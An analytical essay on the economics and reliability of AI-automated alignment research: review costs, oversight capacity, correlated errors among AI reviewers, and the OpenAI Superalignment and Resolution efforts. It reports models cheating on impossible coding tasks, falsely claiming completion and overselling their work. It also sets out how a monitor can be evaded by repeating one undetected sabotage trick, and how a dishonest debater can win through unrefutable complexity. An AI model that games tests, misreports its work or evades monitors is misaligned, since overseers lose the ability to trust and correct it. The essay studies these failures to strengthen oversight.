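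Later that month OpenAI claimed a proof about another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct, so how soon anyone else can use the result now depends on how long they take to check it.

The Navier–Stokes proof is also an exception to the rule that production costs hardly matter. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that the model's output would have cost a customer about $22 million at retail prices. Even 10,000 hours of expert checking would cost only $1.5 million. For such projects, cheaper AI labour would reduce the cost of a sound result almost one for one. A funder needs to know whether g or v is larger before deciding which to reduce.

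### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean makes the $5 check in the formula look realistic. It also removes the need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a small, well-tested program checks the steps. For alignment theory, however, people need to check more than whether the proof is valid.

Suppose an agent proves a theorem about a monitor that watches an AI system for sabotage. The theorem assumes that the monitor has a 40% chance of catching each attempt, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability that it catches at least one of ten attempts is then 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. Lean, a proof checker, can establish that this conclusion follows from the assumptions, and no experiment could overturn that proof.

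But a real AI system might find one trick that the monitor can't see and use it all ten times. The attempts would then not be independent, and the monitor might catch none of them. The theorem would still be true, but it would not describe that system. Someone also has to ask whether the theorem's definition of sabotage covers the behaviour that people fear. Lean can't settle whether the attempts are independent in practice or whether the definition is adequate, because the answers depend on how the system behaves and what people want.

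For an alignment theorem, v therefore includes at least the cost of checking the proof, checking that the formal statement means what readers think it means, and checking that its assumptions hold for an actual AI system. Lean makes only the first of these cheap. If it replaced three of the expert's four hours, a sound result would cost (22 + 5 + 150)/0.5, or $354. That is far less than $1,244, but more than six times the $54 it would cost if a machine check were enough.

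The third part may also require new experiments on large models. If so, v would include the cost of computing power as well as people, and the experiments would need checking too.

### How much work people can review

The dollar cost of review understates the problem when there are no more reviewers to hire. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that the available people can review properly in a given time. Once agents produce more than that, paying for more agents only adds to the unreviewed work.

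Transformer estimated that the field had roughly 600 full-time researchers in 2025. If all of them spent 20 hours a week on reviews and each review took four hours, they could review 3,000 results a week, which is a generous upper limit. About 430 agents that each finished one result a day would produce that many. With twice as many agents, the researchers could review only half the results.

Laboratories already run far more agents than this at once. OpenAI used some 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages over a few days. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours, or about four working years, to skim them all. People can check a proof without reading the messages, but they might have to read many of them to find out whether the agents had cheated, hidden a failure or done something they weren't supposed to do.

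A funder can still gain something from agents beyond the limit if an easily computed score identifies the best candidates for review. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and people needed to look closely at only the few that scored highest. Without a reliable score, people have little to guide their choice of what to review.

Data from AI developers suggest that human review declines as automation grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed a steady 80% or so of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

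The review rate fell most for work by what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. It dropped below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories. But the rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use.

### Do reviewers trust automated work too much?

People may also stop looking carefully at the work they do review. He and colleagues cite older research on automation, which found that people come to rely too heavily on a system when they can't keep up with it. The growth in silent approvals at their company is consistent with that finding. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core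 members.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes received about 9% more comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also spent about 20% longer in review and were no less likely to get a human reviewer.

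These findings can be reconciled if the main problem is volume. Reviewers at that company were, if anything, more careful with each piece of AI work than with comparable human work. But they had twice as much to review, so everything got less attention on average. If that is right, warning reviewers not to trust AI won't help much, and they need less to review or more time.

None of these studies measured how many errors the reviewers missed, and reviewers can comment on code without understanding it. They may therefore still trust machine-made work too much, particularly in research, where fluent writing can make a bad experiment hard to spot.

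### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

AI systems can also review research, which could give reviewing a flat price too and remove the bottleneck. The formal proofs are the strongest example, because an AI system translated the arguments and a simple program checked them. No such program exists for ordinary research, so the value of AI review there depends on how many errors the AI reviewer finds.

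The direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. The most useful measurement comes from Li and colleagues' logs, in which the best model found 73% of the cheating commands. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers reviewed only bad papers. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers covered most of the code and reverts did not rise, but this is little evidence of how many faults the reviewers caught.

The evidence from mathematics is so far only anecdotal. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". Until an expert checks, this can't be counted as either a real discovery or a false alarm. Hansen's team reports that a newer OpenAI model agreed with the team's concern about the Navier–Stokes lemma, but agreeing with a specific criticism is easier than finding the fault in a long paper.

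An imperfect AI reviewer can still be a very useful filter. Suppose each review costs $5, and the reviewer passes 90% of sound candidates and 30% of faulty ones. The 30% is close to the miss rate in Li and colleagues' test. An expert then checks every candidate that passes, at $600 each. For simplicity, assume the expert makes no mistakes.

| Cost of one sound result | Half of candidates sound | One in ten sound |
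|---|---|---|
| An expert checks everything | $1,244 | $6,220 |
| AI filter first, then an expert | $860 | $2,700 |
| Perfect filter first, then an expert | $654 | $870 |

Filtering candidates with AI reviewers can save the time experts would spend on bad work, so it helps most when few candidates are sound. If one in ten is sound, the filter more than halves the cost per confirmed result and lets the same experts confirm two and a half times as many. Even a perfect filter leaves that cost above $600, because an expert still checks each result that gets through. Reducing it further would require accepting some results that no person has checked.

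Adding more reviewers is one way to make AI review safer. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of faults, two together miss 9% and three miss 2.7%, but reviewers that tend to miss the same faults would do much worse.

Experts can also check a random sample. Suppose AI reviewers have accepted 10,000 results, and experts check 100 of them for $60,000, or $6 per accepted result. If the experts find no faults, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The cost of this audit hardly grows with the amount of research, so oversight capacity doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of agents. If the experts find 25 faults, they learn that the AI reviewers are unreliable, but not which of the other 9,900 results are wrong.

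The calculation works only if the experts can recognise the faults and the sample resembles the rest. It suits research in which one wrong result in 40 does little harm, such as a search for promising training methods that others will test again. If a company relies on a single result to decide whether a model is safe to release, an expert should check that result directly, however good the average is.

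## When many AI-written papers share the same error

A company deciding whether a new model is safe to release will usually have many research results to weigh. Experts could check each result, find no fault, and still draw a badly wrong conclusion from the whole set if all the results depend on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute make this a central part of their case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. AI systems might also sabotage the research deliberately, but the argument holds even if none of them does. Shared errors limit how much more evidence a funder can get by paying for more AI labour.

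### From research results to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents. Agent N works with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. Their research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. To deploy Agent N+1, the developer needs this estimate to show a low risk and to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred models given a 1% risk estimate would be scheming. Once deployed, Agent N+1 helps to assess Agent N+2, so one mistaken assessment can lead to others.

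The agents and researchers might find no way to align the successor, but then they would know that they had failed. A persuasive assessment that is wrong would be worse, and it could come about in two ways:

- In an output-level failure, a paper reaches a wrong conclusion and the reviewers miss it.
- In an aggregation-level failure, every paper is right about its own result and its own uncertainty, but whoever combines the papers misjudges how likely they are to be wrong together.

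Paying experts to check each paper protects against output-level failures. It protects much less against aggregation-level failures, because each paper may be sound on its own.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people agree on whether they see one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is *systematically* wrong. Adding reviewers evens out random disagreement, but it doesn't help if most of them are biased in the same direction. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

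Alignment research has many such tasks because nobody can directly measure what matters most. A developer can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts what a powerful model would do in that position. Combining many results into one estimate and deciding which research to pursue take similar judgement.

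Even work that looks clear-cut requires such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario, and how to interpret what the model does. Training the agent on human feedback won't correct these judgements if the people giving feedback are systematically wrong, because the agent will learn to produce whatever they approve of.

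### Why machine errors may be harder to find

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect a bigger problem with automated research.

Optimisation pressure is one reason many AI-written papers can share the same error. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges rate highly, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that judges miss. Current models already show signs of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work and downplay problems, mostly on harder tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, the organisation's chief scientist, told Transformer that training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work because they would lose reward for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45%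 of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can often catch errors this crude, but subtler ones will remain if developers train away only the errors they can see.

Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. However, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 46 openly available models with people on everyday reasoning problems and found that they made similar errors. This is only partly reassuring, since reviewers may not notice a mistake they would have made themselves.

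Agents that share weights, training data and training methods may produce more similar research than separate people would. In the experiment on ten alignment failures, for example, the agents' methods grew more alike as each run went on.

Shared weaknesses become harder to track as the number of papers grows, because any two papers might have one in common. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while 1,000 papers form almost 500,000.

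Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments behind a method for aligning a system far more capable than they are. This reason is the most speculative, because people can still read and understand most of what current models write.

### Why correction may come too late

Science copes with bad judgement because later work exposes earlier mistakes. This happens quickly in fields where ideas are easy to test, such as physics, and more slowly in fields such as psychology. Correction can be very slow. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud but helped to cement a theory about the disease's cause. Scientists cited the theory thousands of times, and it may have misled the field for nearly 20 years.

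Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake this way. The decisive test of a safety assessment is how the model behaves after release, and if the assessment was too optimistic, the model may cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must make these difficult judgements reliably the first time.

This conclusion depends on how much harm the model could do. Developers can release a weaker model, see how it misbehaves and retrain it, and the lessons may help with the next model. But judging how well those lessons apply to a much more capable model is itself hard to supervise.

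### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The risk of scheming looks very low to a reader who treats the papers as independent, but the true risk is much higher if the theory might be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on these risks, so the ones here are invented.

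Suppose each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, we multiply the ten 3-to-1 ratios and get 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe below 0.002%.

Suppose the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is, all ten papers will look favourable whether or not the model is safe. An unsafe model would then get ten favourable papers at least 20% of the time. A safe model would get them at most 100% of the time, so the joint ratio can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. Someone who began at even odds should still think there is at least a one in six chance that the model is unsafe.

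The ratio can be well below 5. Let a be the chance that a paper on a safe model comes out favourable when the assumption is true. The chance for an unsafe model is then a/3, and

joint ratio = (0.8·a¹⁰ + 0.2) / (0.8·(a/3)¹⁰ + 0.2)

The ratio is just under 5 if a = 1 and about 2.4 if a = 0.9. With a = 0.9, it peaks at about 3.5 after three favourable papers and then falls. Sound research on a safe model would occasionally produce an unfavourable result, so a long run of favourable ones suggests that the assumption has failed, and a hundred out of a hundred would be almost no evidence that the model is safe.

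Both calculations rest on strong assumptions. The figure of 59,049 holds only if the papers' results are independent once we know whether the model is safe. The limit of 5 holds only if the shared assumption is equally likely to be false for safe and unsafe models, and if a paper is certain to report a favourable result when it is false. If the assumption were false for 40% of unsafe models, the limit would drop to 2.5. If a paper could still report an unfavourable result when the assumption is false, the limit would be higher.

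Testing the shared assumption can raise the limit, but adding an eleventh paper of the same kind can't, however little it costs. If a test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the limit would rise from 5 to 50. A funder could also pay for papers that don't depend on that assumption. If five papers relied on one theory and five on another, and each theory had an independent 20% chance of being false, the limit would be 25.

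### The effective number of results

Results can also be related without all standing or falling together. Suppose n results estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between the errors, and 1 means that they move together perfectly. If a single estimate has variance σ², the average of all n has variance σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average is therefore as precise as the average of

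n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ.

| Results bought | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 4.81 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 4.98 | 1.998 |

At ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent results never exceeds 2, however many papers a funder buys. In the earlier example of expert checking, each sound result cost $1,244. At that price, going from 10 results to 100 would cost about $112,000 and add about a sixth of an independent result.

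This decline is steeper than the logarithmic curve from the first section. With ρ = 0.5, the second paper is worth 22 times as much as the eleventh, compared with about seven times on the logarithmic curve.

The formula assumes that every pair of results has the same correlation and that the reader takes a simple average. It measures precision, not the chance that the conclusion is right. It also applies only to results about the same question, so a thousand papers, each on a different problem, could all be worth having. But an overall safety assessment has to combine its evidence to answer a single question.

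### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The available measurements of ρ come from models that answer test questions or judge other models' work. They don't apply directly to alignment papers, but they show whether models from different companies tend to be wrong in the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys or especially tempting wrong options. But more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers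 and, in the second set, shared designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which adjusts for how much two models would agree by chance given each one's accuracy. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

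Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. After adjusting for accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An AI reviewer may therefore be most lenient towards the kind of errors it would make itself.

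*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is one of two newer papers that used the formula for the effective number. It asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

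In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two replies. Their ten "open" judges were five small, openly available models, each given two prompts.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Open judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
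| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The three leading models judged 400 pairs and were right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, with an uncertainty range of 0.42 to 0.68 because each model made only about 30 errors. On a second set of questions, where the models were much less accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

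With correlations this high, a second AI reviewer would catch far fewer of the faults that the first one missed. The two reviewers in the earlier example, who each missed 30% of faults, would both miss about 21% instead of 9% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues also found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a proper test found no significant difference.

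*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.77, among the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two models that always forecast near 50% would have errors near −0.5 whenever an event happens and near +0.5 whenever it doesn't. Their errors would be highly correlated even if their forecasts were uncorrelated.

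### Can funders mix different models?

Buying research and review from several companies' models seems to do little on its own to prevent shared errors. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different families, compared with about 0.44 within a family. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that frontier models from different companies were about as closely correlated as three Gemini models were with one another.

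Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the weaker models are also wrong more often. On the main test, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On the second set of questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68%. A funder would need to test a mixture on the kind of work it is meant to review.

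Using another type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors.

There is more hope for generating ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. They found that much of the measured similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for this. Changing the prompts reliably made the answers more varied, which could help agents explore more research directions, but varied ideas can still share an assumption.

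### Human researchers share errors too

Human scientists attend the same universities, read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so a fair comparison with AI has to account for correlated errors among humans too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models.

That comparison is biased in favor of people because the official answers were the majority view of the human annotators, so a mistake made by most of them became the correct answer and couldn't count as a human error. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing from the pooled answers as if the annotators were interchangeable. On a task with answers that didn't come from these annotators, the models were still equivalent to only about two independent judges, but there was no human panel to compare them with.

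AI systems learn from human writing, so they may make some of the same errors as the people who review their work. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that in 15 of 22 kinds of problem, one small model's answers matched individual people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched each other. If research errors follow the same pattern, a human reviewer would be a less independent check than a funder might hope.

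The evidence shows that copies of a few AI models can't be counted as independent researchers. We don't know how much worse they are than a human field of the same size, because nobody has compared the two on alignment research.

### Shrinking the evidence, or mapping it

If a large body of papers is hard to combine, an agent could select the few most important ones for people to read, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious alternative called compactification, in which an agent produces a few new research outputs that capture what the original papers found. A second agent reads only these outputs and tries to predict the original papers' conclusions. More accurate predictions indicate a better compactification.

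A compactification of the papers would save people's time, and its score gives agents something to improve. But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, so if they all share an error, the ideal compactification will reproduce it. It still helps because it is short enough for people to examine, which gives them a better chance of noticing the error.

Researchers could also map the evidence in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from each claim to the claims that depend on it and each connection has a probability. In the example of ten papers, an arrow would run from the shared theory to every paper, so the joint ratio calculated from the network would stay below 5 to 1. Safety engineers already use such networks.

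A network can include only the connections that somebody has thought of, and some are hard to spot. Suppose someone tosses two coins and records how each one landed and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third, so checking papers in pairs could miss the connection. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

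Methods that split a hard judgement into easier ones have a related weakness. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue over a claim until a person has only one small point left to judge. This works well when the claim follows logically from its parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods can't recombine parts that are uncertain and correlated, as the evidence in a safety assessment would be.

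Money could help develop these methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing them on problems with known answers, such as finished research too recent for a model to have learned about. Researchers could then see which errors people and agents both miss.

### Leike's more optimistic view

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has long been more hopeful. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

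Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it spent much of 2025 on them. He doesn't think this rules out automated alignment research, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision and the behaviour of commercial models. He also sets a more modest goal than aligning a superhuman system directly, which is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are and that they trust to do it. Since this model would work at a human level, people could still understand its research. It could then work on aligning a superhuman system.

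Leike also points to recent success. Automated audits found that Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025, and simple changes to training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour almost to zero. The audits use AI systems as auditors and judges, so shared errors could affect them, but he says other tests and users' impressions are consistent with the results. This is good evidence that developers can correct the failures they know how to look for.

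His remedies for poor research judgement are to let models try many things, filter the findings, and have models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication can rule out lucky results and coding mistakes, but it is a poor way to find a shared error, because a model that repeats an experiment with the same mistaken assumption will probably get the same result. By the formula for the effective number, ten replications whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would be worth less than two independent ones. Replication by people or models with a different method would be worth much more, but would probably cost more too.

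Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less about everyday research than about the final judgement of whether a model is safe. AI labour is already valuable for everyday research. In an informal poll that Leike describes, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. While people still review the important results, they can instruct the agents to avoid recurring mistakes, but only those that at least one reviewer recognises.

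Relying on people alone is also risky. If AI labour speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research depends on scarce, slower human researchers, the safety research may arrive too late to be useful, even if it contains fewer shared errors. Carlsmith accepts that automated alignment research could fail in many ways, but thinks people should try extremely hard to make it work.

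## Two attempts to buy alignment research with compute

OpenAI set out to automate alignment research in 2023, and a nonprofit called Resolution did the same in 2026. OpenAI broke up its team after ten months, and Resolution is only about six months old, so neither attempt shows how much safety a large budget buys. Their histories are still useful to a funder because both organizations needed computing power and people, and neither found them easy to get.

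### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then running it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and the company set a four-year deadline. The team first needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. It would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the procedure detected them.

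OpenAI tried to avoid the talent bottleneck by recruiting from outside the field. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he wanted machine-learning researchers who had not worked much on alignment. OpenAI also promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the effort over the next four years.

That promise was vaguer than it sounds. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute. The pledge was also a share of a fixed stock, so it wouldn't grow as OpenAI's computing power did. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in 2023 and tripled that every year (an invented growth rate). The pledge would be 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. By the fourth year, OpenAI would have 2,700 units, and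 the five pledged units would be less than 0.2% of the total.

### What the team received

The public record of the team's work is short. In December 2023, the team published its paper on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, which introduced the score that Wen and colleagues' agents later tried to raise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, thanked him and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much compute the team used.

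The more specific claims come from anonymous sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They agreed that the team never got close to 20%. It had a share of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more. One source added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant an equal amount each year or almost everything in the fourth year.

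Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. One disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of a magazine investigation, gives a much more exact figure of between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. The summary is weak evidence for that figure, and it isn't clear what the percentage is a share of.

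The anonymous accounts fit Leike's signed one, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the team wanted more computing power than it got. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years would have run until mid-2027 and other teams' work could have counted toward it. But if managers meant to keep the promise, it is odd that they turned down requests from a team so far below its share.

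None of this tests whether money can buy alignment research from AI systems. Resolution's founders say it became feasible for agents to run experiments in late 2025. With more chips in 2023, the team's 25 or so people would mainly have run larger experiments.

The episode does test the supply of computing power. The best argument for slower diminishing returns was that a safety group could buy as much AI labour as it liked at a flat price. Superalignment could not buy any and had to compete with other OpenAI teams for chips. Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had the standing to win that contest. An outside group with cash can rent chips without anyone's permission.

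### A $160 million grant

Resolution is an outside group of this kind. One of its founders is Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. His co-founders come from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small organisation that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. The group launched in June 2026 as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later. When Irving opened the first round of hiring, he explained that a start-up already had the name.

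In July, Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. The base grant is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The full amount would nearly equal the $168 million that Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

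The announcement doesn't give the grant period or the split between staff and computing power. In its launch post, Resolution planned for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. As a rough estimate, if 60 people cost $500,000 each a year, including overheads, and the full grant lasts three years, staff would take $30 million of the $53 million available each year. That would leave about $23 million a year for computing power, or $6 million with only the base.

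At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for inference, $23 million would keep about 660 agents running around the clock for a year, if none of it were spent on GPUs for experiments. If each agent finished one result a day, they would produce about 4,600 a week. Sixty people spending half their time on review could check 300 a week if each result took four hours. About fourteen of every fifteen results would have to go unread, or something other than a person would have to sort them first.

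By December 2026, Resolution seems not to have published its headcount, its spending or any results from automated research. It had the money and was hiring, which is about normal for an organisation that age.

### Proofs and experiments as two filters

Irving and his co-founder Jacob Pfau also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the critique that warned that many papers could share one error, and they have not withdrawn it. Resolution concedes in its launch post that automation may not work in time even if the AI systems aren't scheming. It plans to screen out false progress by combining theory with experiments.

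An agent might write down a simplified mathematical model of a training method and try to prove that the method keeps a system honest. If the proof fails, people can drop the idea without having spent much on it. If it succeeds, the theory predicts the result of an experiment, which another agent then runs.

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate ideas are sound, and each of two filters passes 90% of sound ideas and 30% of unsound ones. One filter alone passes 9 sound ideas and 27 unsound ones. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, about 8 sound and 8 unsound ideas pass both, which raises the sound share from a quarter to a half. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, as among the three leading AI judges in Hossain and colleagues' test, the sound share would rise only to about a third. Pairing a proof with an experiment is attractive because they go wrong for different reasons more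 often than two language models do.

The theorem and the experiment can still both pass a bad idea if they use the same poor definition of honesty, even if a computer has checked the proof. Resolution accepts that its theories will be too simple for any proof to be conclusive, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It expects people to keep supplying much of that judgement while it collects data that might teach models to do so.

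In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example of what theory could add. He described debate experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, until she found one she couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and the honest debater could only insist that there must be one.

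The problem is easy to state theoretically, and the theoretical version could apply to any method in which a strong model justifies its answers to a weaker judge. But an agent testing AI debate on current models might never find it, because according to Irving those models can't sustain a debate for more than a few turns. Thousands of such experiments could make debate look safe, and a theorist who knew about the problem would not pay for them.

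Irving also expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental work, because proofs can be checked, which gives models a clear signal to learn from. Cotton-Barratt thinks conceptual research is the hardest kind to automate. They are mostly talking about different tasks. Agents can be scored on proving a stated theorem but not on choosing the definitions, so they could produce theorems much faster while the supply of good definitions hardly grew.

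### Why so many tokens?

Most of Resolution's expected impact comes from the case where automation succeeds, which would take "lots of tokens". In an invented example, automation has a 20% chance of working and producing 50 units of progress, and the organisation produces 5 units if automation fails. The expected total is 14 units, 10 of which come from the unlikely success. Extra tokens are close to worthless unless automation succeeds.

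This explains why the founders want the money in stages. They set out to raise $100–150 million first, then at least ten times as much if they could show that agents can usefully explore many lines of research in parallel. A funder who waits for that evidence avoids buying a billion dollars of tokens that achieve little. Staging doesn't make success more likely, and the judgement that most of the value lies in success is the founders' own.

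They don't expect returns to stay high within one line of research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that spending on tokens usually has "strong diminishing returns", so he would keep funding several areas even if time were very short. The first areas are learning theory, scalable oversight (ways for AI to help supervise AI), complexity theory, the study of models' personas, agent foundations and philosophy. If each of these six had an independent 10% chance of an important success, the chance of at least one would be 47%. A funder who put all the money into one area would have six times as much to spend there, but would need to raise its chance of success from 10% to 47% to do as well.

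The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since the areas will share tools and ideas and report to the same chief scientist. Resolution plans to give each research director a good deal of autonomy, which should reduce the dependence somewhat.

### Sixty small grants or one large one

Irving's former colleagues on the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with the fund they ran, the Alignment Project. He describes that fund as a bet on building up the field, and Resolution as a shift towards using machines.

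| | Alignment Project | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | over £27 million (about $36 million) | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
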